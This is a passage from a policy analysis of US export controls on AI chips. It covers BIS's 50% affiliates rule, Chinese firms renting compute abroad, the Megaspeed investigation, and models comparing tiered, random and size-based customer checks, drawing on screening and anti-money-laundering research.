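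BIS wrote its affiliates rule for the narrower problem of companies getting around the Entity List, which names foreign companies and other parties that need licences for US goods. Previously, the list's restrictions covered a listed company's branches but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries, unless BIS listed those too. A listed company could therefore set up a new subsidiary and keep buying until BIS found it. The affiliates rule would automatically extend the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties.

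Holland & Hart's *BIS Expands End-User Controls Through Adoption Of 50 Percent Rule* (2025) notes that the rule counts ownership, not control, and that restrictions pass only downwards. If a listed company buys half of a German firm, the German firm becomes restricted, but its other shareholders do not. The rule also leaves out American companies, even those with a listed majority owner, according to National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule*.

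The ultimate-parent test works badly when no owner has a majority, and adding stakes together solves this problem. In an example from the Federal Register, two listed companies own 35% and 15% of a third company. The third company might have no parent under the ultimate-parent test, but the two stakes add up to 50%. BIS would then apply the stricter owner's terms to the whole company, even if that owner held only 15%. A tiered system of customer verification would need a similar rule for a company with owners from several tiers.

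Adding up owners' shares is more questionable for whole countries than for companies on the Entity List. Two listed companies might well cooperate to get around the list. Forty unrelated Chinese investment funds that each own 1.3% of a German company hold 52% between them, but they may never have spoken to each other. A regulator that adds up their shares will treat some companies as Chinese even though nobody in China controls them.

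BIS chose a 50% threshold partly because exporters already made this calculation for Treasury sanctions, so a lower threshold would have required new work. It asked for comments on whether to go lower, and it can still list a company below the threshold if it has specific evidence against that company. Under the affiliates rule, BIS could penalize an exporter that did not know who owned its customer, whereas liability for the new licence requirement under the Remote Access Rule depends on the seller's knowledge.

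The rule was in effect for six weeks, from 29 September 2025 until BIS suspended it on 10 November. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that BIS has extended the one-year suspension through 10 January 2027, and that the requirements will return after that unless BIS acts. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links the date to the trade truce in which China suspended its export restrictions on rare earth minerals. Whether the rule returns may therefore depend more on trade talks with China than on whether 50% is the right threshold.

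Crowell & Moring also write that exporters must still follow Red Flag 29, which tells them to determine what share of a customer belongs to listed companies. This is puzzling because the suspended rule created that red flag. Exporters would be wise to ask about ownership anyway, since they may have only a few weeks to prepare.

### Counting through a chain

Many owners hold their shares through other companies, so any ownership threshold also needs a rule for counting indirect ownership. Suppose a Beijing group owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of a Dutch customer. Multiplying the two stakes gives the group 36% of the customer. This is its share of the profits. If the customer pays out €100, the holding company gets €60, and €36 of that belongs to the group.

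The Beijing group's power over the customer is greater than its share of the profits. It owns 60% of the holding company, so it can normally choose the holding company's board. That board can use the holding company's 60% stake in the customer to outvote all the other shareholders. The group has majority control at each step and is the customer's ultimate parent.

| Method | Result | Over a 25% line? | Over a 50% line? |
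|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the shares | 36% | Yes | No |
| Count each majority-owned company in full | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| Look for the ultimate parent | Beijing group | No percentage needed | No percentage needed |

Winston & Strawn's *The BIS 50 Percent Ownership Rule* (2025) confirms that BIS calculates ownership through a chain of companies in the same way as the Treasury, applying the 50% test at each step instead of multiplying the percentages. In BIS's example, two listed companies own 35% and 15% of a company, which then buys 50% of another. The company it buys into is also covered, although multiplication would give the two listed companies only 25% of it.

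Multiplying ownership stakes understates control more as the chain gets longer. A group that owns 51% at each of four steps controls the company at the bottom, but its share of the profits is only 0.51⁴, or about 7%. If a 25% threshold were applied to the multiplied stake, the group would not be listed as an owner.

Step-by-step counting can also miss a large owner. Suppose the Beijing group owns 45% of the Dutch customer directly and 45% of the holding company that owns the other 55%. By multiplication, the group has 45% + (0.45 × 55%) = 69.75% of the customer, and it would receive that share of the profits. Step-by-step counting gives the group only 45%, below the 50% line, because it leaves out the holding company's stake when the group owns less than half of the holding company.

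Whether the Beijing group controls this customer depends on the holding company's other shareholders. If they act together, they can outvote the group there and then use the holding company's 55% to outvote it at the customer. If they are passive investors, the group probably controls both companies. To find out, a cloud provider needs to see the shareholders and voting rights of every company in the chain, so it should ask for an ownership chart instead of a single percentage.

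## Routing through lightly checked countries

An ownership chart helps only if someone asks for it. A Chinese company that wants advanced chips can obtain the computing power in a country where sellers and data centers ask customers fewer questions. Much of this routing was open and apparently legal until November 2026, but reports often group it with smuggling.

### Three routes to the same chips

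The simplest route is to rent from a data center in a third country. Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, summarizes a Financial Times report that the two companies trained some of their latest models this way in Singapore and Malaysia, on Nvidia chips owned by operators from outside China.

This route also runs through countries outside Southeast Asia. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Those chips have an aggregate TPP of 540 million, 45 times the threshold that BIS later set. Carnegie wrote in May 2026 that such arrangements were "not clandestine or illicit", but BIS now says its 2023 rule already covered some of them.

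A second route is to use a subsidiary or an intermediary. A Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary could rent chips as freely as its parent, but since November 2023 it has needed a licence to buy advanced chips for its own data center. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for licences to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned the applications without action.

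Whether an intermediary broke the law depended on what it did. A reseller that rented capacity and passed it on to an ordinary Chinese company was probably in the same legal position as the data center. A company that bought chips on behalf of a Chinese group could break the 2023 rule, even if the chips stayed outside China. TechRadar's *Banned Chinese firms are simply renting US cloud tech* describes an earlier Financial Times report on Chinese AI groups that gained access to US chips through intermediaries. Carnegie counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries, though they did not necessarily obtain it.

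The third route is physical diversion, which was illegal throughout. Somebody buys chips for a permitted destination and then ships them to China without a licence.

| Route | Before 19 November 2026 | Under the Remote Access Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Renting from an independent data center abroad | Widely treated as legal; BIS disputes this where one Chinese company was the main user | The data center's chips need a licence if restricted companies get more than 12 million aggregate TPP |
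| Renting through a subsidiary | Same as for its parent | Same threshold; the parent's headquarters count |
| Using an intermediary | Depended on whether it bought chips for a Chinese company | Same threshold, if the computing is "to or for" a restricted company |
| Shipping chips to China | Illegal without a licence | Illegal without a licence, and chips for the five diversion-risk countries generally need one too |

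### How much Chinese companies rent

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, citing Nikkei Asia, reports the estimate that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report that draws on the South China Morning Post, gives the underlying amounts. Remote access provides the equivalent of 1 million H100s out of 4.6 million in 2026, and would provide 2.8 million out of 8.8 million in 2027. These shares are 22% and 32%, slightly less than a quarter and a third.

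The institute adds up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and rented capacity. Its 2027 figure matters most for policy, because renting would account for 1.8 million of the 4.2 million H100-equivalents that China would gain in a year. But the institute used the forecast to argue for tighter limits on cloud access, so it presumably assumed that the Remote Access Rule would not be in force.

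In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that remote access accounted for more than a third of China's computing power. Its November estimate, which used a new model, was roughly a fifth. The drop reflects the change of model, so it isn't evidence that Chinese companies rented less. In clusters large enough to train the most advanced AI models, the rented share rises to a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If those chips make up a fifth of China's total, the total is around 6 million, well above the institute's 4.6 million. The two sources agree more closely on the share than on the amounts, and ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative.

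Rented capacity is the hardest part of China's computing power to estimate because it is recorded in private contracts. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count every chip China had procured by any means, while a companion article worked backwards from the computing power that Chinese models need. The May 2026 blog post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* says researchers have a reasonably good idea of how much physical computing power China makes and acquires, but not of how much it rents. It adds that licences for H200s reportedly limit each Chinese customer to 75,000 chips, while rentals had no such cap.

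Data on individual sites give firmer evidence of where the renting happens. Using figures from the research organization Epoch AI, ChinaTalk counts about 700,000 H100-equivalents added between January and October 2026 at sites with probable Chinese tenants in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia. Three Johor sites hold roughly 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. The tenants' identities are partly guesswork, however. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from an unnamed company with "a leading short-form video platform", which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. The count also covers large sites better than small ones, so it would probably miss a company that rents 500 chips in an ordinary data center.

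Southeast Asia's rise among the top importers of AI chips fits this pattern, but import figures do not separate renting from smuggling, so estimates of smuggling need other evidence. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) started from indictments and investigative reporting, which point to nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, it estimated with 90% confidence that the true total was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The low end reflects the documented cases, and the rest of the range depends on assumptions about what investigators missed.

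Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power at the end of 2025. The Institute for Progress puts the smuggled share at a fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. The two shares do not necessarily conflict, because the institute's total is for 2026 and includes rented chips.

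### Singapore's 22% and 1%

Singapore often comes up in this debate because, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, it accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales, but only 1% of the chips are used there. This gap looks like evidence that a fifth of Nvidia's chips disappeared in transit.

The original figures measure billing and deliveries. The 22% matches Nvidia's quarterly report for the three months to October 2024, in which customers billed in Singapore accounted for $7.7 billion of $35.1 billion in revenue. Nvidia explained in its annual report that customers use Singapore to centralize their invoices and that the products almost always go elsewhere. The 1% appears to come from Tan See Leng, a Singapore minister, who told parliament in February 2025 that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue.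 He did not say how many chips were running in the country.

An American company could therefore pay for its chips through a Singapore office and have them delivered to Texas, and the sale would widen the gap even though no chips were diverted. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026 that most advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. The gap still matters for verification, because a smuggler's order would be hard to notice among so many legitimate orders billed to Singapore. To find one, investigators need delivery records.

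### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is the best-known case of suspected routing. According to Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, it emerged in 2023 from an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company backed by state investors. It then bought a surprisingly large quantity of Nvidia chips for a new company. Reported totals are roughly $2 billion (Shilov, citing the New York Times), more than $4.8 billion over two years (The Tech Portal), and at least $7.5 billion (ChinaTalk). The earliest figure covers a shorter period, which may explain part of the difference.

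UDN's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, a Taiwanese summary of the New York Times investigation, says Megaspeed supplied the chips to data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia, from which Chinese companies may have used them remotely. That would not necessarily have been illegal, but it could have been if Megaspeed was acting on behalf of a Chinese company.

The investigation has lasted more than two years:

- 2024: The US Commerce Department opens an investigation. In September, US officials visit the data center of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary and find some chips still in their boxes. They suspect diversion but have no firm proof.
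- February 2025: Singapore's police and customs begin their own investigation of several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations when buying servers.
- May 2025: Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- June 2025: Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singapore officials inspect the company and interview its chief executive.
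- October 2025: Senator Tom Cotton asks Commerce to investigate Megaspeed's ownership.
- November 2026: The Commerce and Justice departments publish an account of the investigation, which Justice now leads as a criminal case.

Newsmax's *Cotton to Lutnick* (2025) reports that Cotton's letter warned of possible shell companies and subsidiaries that funneled chips to China. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* gives the official timeline and covers a letter from Senator Maria Cantwell accusing Commerce of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings.

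Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China and says it conducted "legitimate and lawful business", according to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*. In their statement, the departments announced no charges against the company or its former chief executive, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. They said prosecutors had charged 17 people in six other investigations into smuggling semiconductors worth billions of dollars.

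The public facts fit all three routes. Megaspeed may have rented legally to Chinese customers, bought chips for a Chinese company that could not buy them itself, or sent some chips on to China. Counting the machines in Malaysia would help establish whether chips were sent on. Investigators need contracts, payment records and records of who used the chips to distinguish between the first two routes.

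Nvidia's checks did not settle the matter. In October 2025 a spokesperson said Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion and had confirmed that Megaspeed was headquartered in Singapore and had no Chinese shareholders. But Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed four months earlier, possibly as a precaution. Another seller that relied on the public statement would have had no reason to stop.

### Experiments with shell companies and banks

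A customer that wants to hide can also form a new company in a low-risk country. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how easy this is in *Global Shell Games* (2014). They posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. International standards require such firms to identify their clients. The researchers wrote that they wanted confidentiality, then recorded whether each firm asked for proof of identity.

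Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. These figures exclude the many firms that never answered, some of which may have been refusing a suspicious client.

The researchers randomly varied the supposed client. Some emails came from citizens of small, rich countries with little corruption. Others came from people in countries known for corruption who said they worked in government procurement, or from people in countries associated with terrorism who said they worked for Islamic charities. Firms were less likely to reply to either risky profile. But those that answered the procurement consultants were less likely to demand certified documents from them, the opposite of what a risk-based system should produce. The profiles changed the client's occupation along with the country, so the experiment does not isolate the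 effect of nationality.

Anonymous companies were, unexpectedly, more than three times as hard to obtain from firms in tax havens as from firms in developed countries, and American firms checked customers poorly. A government that listed risky countries by reputation would have put its strictest checks in the wrong places.

Mentioning the international rules in other emails did not make firms more careful, even when the email referred to penalties. Offering to pay extra for confidentiality made them much less likely to ask for certified documents. In a later experiment, *Banking Bad?*, the same researchers approached banks around the world on behalf of companies that posed different levels of risk. The level of risk again made surprisingly little difference to how the banks responded, although regulators expect banks to check risky customers more closely.

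For cloud providers, the most useful result is that a respectable-looking company was easy to get. If a Beijing group can obtain an anonymous company in a developed country by email, the company's certificate gives the provider little protection. The results are also a reason to doubt checks by a business that earns money from the customer, as every data center and reseller does.

The experiments are weaker evidence about large contracts. An incorporation firm earns a modest fee and may never speak to its client, whereas an operator that leases 1,000 H100s for a year will negotiate, check the customer's credit and probably meet its engineers. The researchers also mostly measured first replies, so a firm that seemed careless might have asked for a passport later. The shell-company results date from the early 2010s, and many countries have since tightened their rules on beneficial owners. A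 similar test of cloud providers would be cheap. Researchers could send the same request for 100 chips in the names of companies in Shenzhen, Singapore and Lisbon, then compare what the providers ask each one.

### How well the countermeasures work

Checking a customer's ultimate parent works well for subsidiaries, but it fails when the intermediary has different owners from the company it serves, or owners nobody can identify. If Nvidia was right that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, tracing its parent would have led to Singapore, regardless of who was using the chips. The Remote Access Rule is meant to close this gap by also covering work done for a restricted company, but someone still has to discover the arrangement.

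Adding transit countries to the list works best when routing is concentrated, as it is now. Three sites in Johor hold 94% of the tracked capacity, so listing Malaysia alone means new chips for nearly all of it require a licence, unless the recipient is American. The list mainly addresses diversion, because the 12 million TPP threshold for rented computing already applies to data centers everywhere outside the United States. A Chinese tenant that moves from Johor to Osaka is still subject to that threshold, but a smuggler who starts buying through an unlisted country avoids the destination-based licence.

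Export-control laws in the transit countries would not have stopped the renting either. Maria Monica Wihardja, a researcher quoted by CNA, says Singapore and Malaysia have such laws, Thailand has not fully implemented its own, and Indonesia has no dedicated system. Yet most of the tracked capacity is in Malaysia. A law against re-exporting chips has little effect on customers who use them remotely, so better enforcement in Indonesia or Thailand would do more to stop smuggling than renting.

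The next country used for routing may differ from the last. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told Hindustan Times that middlemen might lease computing power in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. Japan is a plausible choice because Tencent has already rented there and it has no special status as a diversion risk. Kazakhstan seems less convenient, since buyers in parts of Central Asia already needed licences for advanced chips before the AI Diffusion Rule. Officials may also find it hard to predict where routing will go. According to The Tech Portal, an earlier press report on the planned rule had said Norway and South Africa would be among the countries listed, but neither is on the final list.

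Counting linked sites together prevents a customer from staying below the threshold by splitting one large cluster across several buildings. This matters less for very large users, who could hardly stay below it anyway. Chinese companies would need about 1,600 unlinked sites to spread out 1.2 million H100-equivalents with no more than 757 at each. Smaller projects could still stay below the threshold by using unlinked sites.

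The most ambitious countermeasure is to hold suppliers responsible for their customers' customers. BIS tried a version of this in January 2026, when it made approval of some chip sales to China conditional on the recipient screening its remote users. The Remote Access Rule extends the idea to data centers worldwide and pressures suppliers to collect the information.

The Megaspeed case gives mixed evidence on how suppliers behave. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed within about a month of Commerce's request for its records, so a supplier can act fast once the government shows an interest. But Commerce had opened its investigation the year before, and Megaspeed had bought at least $2 billion of chips by then. The incorporation firms in *Global Shell Games* also had a duty to check their customers, and many ignored it. A chip supplier risks more than they did, because it can lose its right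 to export. How much that risk changes behavior depends on enforcement, which ChinaTalk has doubts about.

Existing customers may also escape through the exception for recommender systems. If ByteDance is the company behind 69% of DayOne's revenue, that exception could cover a good part of the computing power in Johor. Chris McGuire, an analyst quoted by ChinaTalk, warned that a broad reading could create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". The data center would have to verify what the chips were being used for, because checking identity would not help when everyone already knew who the customer was.

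### Chips inside the United States

The United States may now be the least restricted country for a Chinese customer renting chips. The Remote Access Rule covers data centers abroad, so it does not apply to a Beijing group that rents 10,000 H100s in Virginia. BIS has few ways to change this under its existing powers. Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that a sale to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent.

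Data centers have plenty of capacity for such customers. ChinaTalk cites a SemiAnalysis forecast, made before the rule, that China's largest cloud companies would lease nearly 4 gigawatts of capacity abroad by 2029. It expects the United States to have 56 gigawatts of data center capacity by the end of 2026. All of the forecast Chinese demand would take up about 7% of that.

Carnegie suggests that the United States may have left cloud access open on purpose. Open access gives American officials "a window into the activities of Chinese tech companies", lets American providers keep the business, and allows the government to threaten to cut off access later. The argument about visibility is stronger for data centers in Virginia than for those in Johor, because American investigators can demand records from a provider in the United States. But those records usually would not show what the customer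 trained.

Large providers may close much of the gap themselves. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions* predicts that big American cloud companies will avoid the risk of serving Chinese customers, especially direct competitors. For example, ChinaTalk reports that in early November 2026, before BIS published the rule, Oracle dropped a reported five-year deal to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials raised concerns. A smaller provider with empty racks and no government contracts has less reason to turn a customer away, and officials are less likely to hear about the deal.

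A front company would also probably try smaller providers first. A Delaware company with a genuine certificate and an American bank account looks like a domestic customer, and *Global Shell Games* found American incorporation firms among the least careful about identifying their clients. The 2024 proposed rule would have made the provider check such a company's beneficial owners before treating it as American. Without that rule, the provider has no general duty to ask who owns the company. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify how the Remote Access Rule treats data centers in the United States, but a clarification could not make a domestic rental count as an export. Closing the gap therefore probably requires domestic identity checks or a new law.

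## What each design catches for the same effort

Customers can weaken a country list by routing through other countries, but a list that misses most of its targets can still catch more than the same number of random checks. There is too little public data on cloud customers to determine exactly when a list loses this advantage, so the comparison below uses invented numbers.

Suppose providers have 100,000 foreign accounts, 5,000 of them from listed countries. The rules bar 100 of the 100,000 customers from renting the chips, 60 from listed countries and 40 from elsewhere. A full check takes ten hours and catches 80% of the prohibited customers who go through it. A light check takes one hour and catches 20%.

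### Tiering against random checks

Under tiering, providers run full checks on the listed group and light checks on everyone else:

- Hours: (5,000 × 10) + (95,000 × 1) = 145,000
- Caught: (60 × 80%) + (40 × 20%) = 48 + 8 = 56

Full checks on all 100,000 accounts would catch 80 of the 100 prohibited customers but take a million hours. In the same number of hours as tiering, a uniform system could give every account a light check and use the remaining 45,000 hours to upgrade 5,000 randomly chosen accounts to full checks. Those 5,000 would include 5 prohibited customers on average, so the system would catch (5 × 80%) + (95 × 20%) = 23.

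Light checks for everyone catch 20 prohibited customers, and each prohibited customer who gets a full check instead adds 0.6 to the expected total. A design that gives full checks to k prohibited customers therefore catches an expected 20 + 0.6k. Tiering has a k of 60 and random selection a k of 5.

Providers could also give everyone the same slightly longer check, of 1.45 hours. If the catch rate rises in a straight line between one hour and ten, this also catches 23. But the first extra half hour may well add the most to the catch rate, for example if it is enough time to look up the parent company. If a 1.45-hour check caught 30%, uniform checking would catch 30, still well short of 56.

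### When customers reroute

Suppose r of the 60 prohibited customers in the listed group pose as customers from unlisted countries. Each one gets a light check instead of a full one, so tiering catches 56 − 0.6r.

| Customers who reroute | Caught by tiering | Caught by random full checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 23 |
| 45 | 29 | 23 |
| 55 | 23 | 23 |
| 60 | 20 | 23 |

The two designs break even when 55 of the 60 reroute, or 92%. At that point about 5 prohibited customers remain among the 5,000 listed accounts. That is one in a thousand, the same rate as in the whole population, so a customer's country no longer predicts risk. If more than 55 reroute, the full checks go to accounts that are less likely than average to belong to prohibited customers.

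The break-even share is this high partly because the example assumes that a light check catches rerouted customers as often as others. A customer that has paid for a clean front company is probably harder to catch. If light checks catch only 5% of rerouted customers, each customer who reroutes means 0.75 fewer catches, and the break-even falls to 44 customers. If, in addition, the 1.45-hour uniform check catches 30%, the break-even falls to about 35, or 58%.

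Only customers who successfully hide their connection to a listed country count towards r. Much of the Chinese renting in Southeast Asia was done openly, so its large volume doesn't show that r is high.

### Checking the largest accounts

A third design ignores country and gives full checks to the 5,000 largest accounts. If 90 of the 100 prohibited customers need enough computing power to be in that group, it catches (90 × 80%) + (10 × 20%) = 74 of them for the same 145,000 hours. Rerouting makes no difference, because a company that moves its registration to Singapore needs the same number of chips.

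The result depends almost entirely on the figure of 90. Checking by size beats tiering without rerouting only if more than 60 of the 100 are among the largest accounts. That seems likely if the rules aim to stop the training of large models, because training takes a lot of computing power whoever does it. It would be a bad assumption if the rules aim to stop hackers. If only 5 of the 100 had large accounts, checking by size would catch 23, no better than choosing at random.

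Customers can also split their orders among small accounts at different providers. If 30 of the 90 use enough accounts, the design catches 56, the same as tiering without rerouting. Splitting would mainly help customers with many separate jobs, since chips that train one model have to be linked.

Counting the prohibited customers caught understates the advantage of checking by size. A prohibited customer with 10,000 chips matters more than one with 50, and this design rarely gives the larger customer a light check.

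Providers can combine size and country by giving full checks to accounts that are both large and listed, or to accounts that are either. Suppose size and country are unrelated, so that 5% of all accounts and 90% of prohibited customers' accounts are large, among listed and unlisted accounts alike. Then 250 accounts are both large and listed, and 54 of them belong to prohibited customers. Another 4,750 accounts are large but unlisted, and 36 of them belong to prohibited customers.

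| Who gets a full check | Hours | Caught if nobody reroutes | Caught if 45 reroute | Caught if all 60 reroute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 accounts at random | 145,000 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Listed accounts | 145,000 | 56 | 29 | 20 |
| Large accounts | 145,000 | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| Accounts both large and listed | 102,250 | 52 | 28 | 20 |
| Accounts either large or listed | 187,750 | 78 | 75 | 74 |
| Every account | 1,000,000 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

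If nobody reroutes, checking only accounts that are both large and listed catches almost as many as ordinary tiering and takes just 2,250 hours beyond the light checks. But it fails in the same way as ordinary tiering once customers hide their country. The licence requirement in the Remote Access Rule also combines size and listing, since it covers only restricted companies and only above 12 million TPP.

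Adding the small listed accounts to a size-based system takes 42,750 more hours and catches only about 3.6 more customers, or nearly 12,000 hours for each one. In this example, country is better used to decide which large accounts to check first.

### Press's square-root rule

In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009), William Press, a computational biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, raised a mathematical objection to concentrating checks on risky groups. He studied screening like that at airports, with one offender hidden in a population of N people. The inspectors know the exact probability p that each person is the offender, and they pick that person with probability q at each check. They keep no record of whom they have cleared, so they may pick the same innocent person many times.

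If the offender is someone whom the inspectors pick with probability q, they need 1/q checks on average to reach that person. Averaging over everyone who might be the offender gives:

expected number of checks = sum of p/q over all N people

If the inspectors pick everyone with equal probability, q is 1/N and the answer is N. Under what Press calls strong profiling, they pick people in proportion to risk, so q equals p. Each of the N terms in the sum is then 1, so the answer is again N, and the inspectors gain nothing even from knowing the risks perfectly. *Racial Profiling No Better than Random Screening* (Schneier, 2009) quotes Press's explanation that the strategy "keeps retesting the same innocent individuals" who happen to have high risk scores.

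The best choice lies in between, with q proportional to the square root of p. Scientific American's *Face Value* gives the example of a traveler who is nine times as likely as average to be a terrorist and should be screened three times as often. This is because extra attention to one person has diminishing returns. A small increase in q shortens the expected search by p/q² per unit of increase. The search is shortest when this figure is the same for everyone, which happens when q is proportional to √p.

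In *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations*, Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013) derive the same rule and compare it with searches in which the inspectors do keep records. Inspectors who can list everyone should work down the list from the highest risk to the lowest.

The cloud example shows how much the records matter. Suppose providers are looking for one prohibited customer, who has a 60% chance of holding one of the 5,000 listed accounts, and a check always recognizes that customer.

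| Method | Average number of checks needed |
|---|---|
| No records, accounts picked at random | 100,000 |
| No records, picked in proportion to risk | 100,000 |
| No records, square-root rule | About 62,400 |
| Records kept, random order | About 50,000 |
| Records kept, listed accounts first | About 22,500 |

Picking customers in proportion to risk takes about 8,300 checks to find a listed offender and 237,500 to find an unlisted one, and the average is exactly 100,000. The square-root rule gives the listed group 22% of the checks instead of 60%.

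Cloud providers are much closer to the bottom row. They have a list of accounts, check each customer at sign-up and can record the result, so they don't have to keep rechecking the same customer. Press's result is therefore a weak argument against tiered checks at sign-up. It applies better to random inspections by several agencies that don't share their findings.

Because providers don't share records, a prohibited customer who fails at one can try the next. If three providers each catch 80% of such customers, and their mistakes are independent, a customer who tries all three has a 49% chance of getting past at least one (1 − 0.8³). This is the opposite of Press's model, in which repeated checks help the inspectors.

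Press also considered checks that sometimes miss the offender. If s is the probability that a check recognizes an offender, the best q is proportional to √(p/s), so people who are harder to recognize get more checks. At equal risk, a provider without records should check a customer with a 20% recognition rate twice as often as one with an 80% rate. This would be a reason to check companies more often if they come from countries with poor ownership registers, even friendly countries.

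When inspectors keep records, the formula in Hoogstrate and Klaassen would have cloud providers run three full checks on every listed account before running one on an unlisted account. In the cloud example, a listed account is 28.5 times as likely as an unlisted one to belong to a prohibited customer. After passing one full check it is still 5.7 times as likely, and after two, 1.14 times. But the formula assumes that each check is an independent chance to notice something, and a forged ownership chart that fooled the first reviewer will probably fool the second.

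### One chance or many

Press made a broader claim in a 2010 article. According to UT Austin's *Racial Profiling to Limit Terror Attacks Is Fundamentally Flawed* (2010), he said that racial profiling does no better than uniform random sampling. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng found a mathematical mistake in the article. When inspectors can check several people at once, Press's formula can give some people a probability above one of being checked. The corrected version checks the riskiest people with certainty and applies the square-root rule to the rest.

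Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, objects more fundamentally to measuring how long inspectors take to find the offender. An airport has to stop an attacker before the flight, so it should minimize the chance that the attacker gets through. Because it has only one opportunity to catch the attacker, it should check as many of the riskiest people as it can and nobody else.

In Meng's example, an airport can check 220 of 880 passengers. Of the 880, 40 each have a 1% chance of being the attacker, 200 each have a 0.25% chance, and 640 each have a 1 in 6,400 chance. Random selection lets the attacker through 75% of the time. The square-root rule reduces this to 33.75%, and checking only the riskiest 220 reduces it to 15%.

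For inspectors without records, the best plan gets closer to random selection as the number of inspection rounds grows, because the main danger becomes the offender they almost never pick. Cloud rentals fall between the single-round and many-round cases. A company has succeeded once it has trained and downloaded a model, but training can take weeks, during which the provider can check again and switch off the chips.

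All these results assume that inspectors know the true probabilities and that offenders don't react. Meng notes that terrorists may game any non-uniform strategy. A prohibited customer could do so cheaply by opening small, harmless accounts in the names of companies from several countries and seeing which get a full check.

### What happened in banking

Banks have used risk-based checks for years, but much of the research on them concerns reports of suspicious transactions, whereas cloud verification mostly concerns who may open an account. Still, both systems rely on private companies that face penalties for missed cases and bear little of the harm from false alarms.

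False alarms are hard to avoid when offenders are rare. Suppose either type of check wrongly flags 1% of legitimate customers in the cloud example. Every design then produces 999 false alarms. Tiering without rerouting catches 56 prohibited customers, so about one flag in 19 is correct. With random full checks, one flag in 44 is correct, and with size-based checks, one in 14 or 15.

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models what happens when fines for missed money laundering are too high. Banks protect themselves by also reporting transactions that are less suspicious, so the authorities receive more reports but learn less from them. Heavy fines could have the same effect on cloud providers. Suppose they led providers to flag 5% of legitimate customers, along with 60 prohibited customers instead of 56. An agency that can investigate 500 flags, chosen at random, would find about 27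 prohibited customers before the change and only 6 after it.

Bures (2012), in *Private Actors in the Fight Against Terrorist Financing*, calls this behavior "defensive compliance", in which financial institutions report even marginally suspicious transactions. According to Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, the United States and European countries adopted risk-based reporting to reduce the number of reports. In most countries, however, the number rose and the quality of the information fell, because companies still feared sanctions for not reporting. The Netherlands was an exception.

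There is also evidence that supervision can improve reporting. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared Italian banks before and after on-site inspections, using other banks as a control. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially when the authorities followed up, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This finding is compatible with Takáts's warning about excessive fines, because inspectors who read the reports can object to useless ones, while a fine for missing a case only encourages banks to file more.

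Banks can also avoid the cost of checking risky customers by dropping them, which is known as de-risking. The best evidence on this concerns correspondent banks, the large international banks through which local banks make payments abroad. *How the Withdrawal of Global Correspondent Banks Hurts Emerging Europe*, by Borchert, de Haas and colleagues, links these banks' withdrawal from the region to the rising cost of complying with rules on financial crime.

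The damage reached companies that had no part in the decision. Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues find in *Broken Relationships* that when a local bank lost its correspondent banks, its business customers exported much less, especially the small and medium-sized ones. These businesses replaced only part of the lost exports with domestic sales, so their revenue and employment fell, and some closed. Total exports also fell in countries more exposed to the withdrawal.

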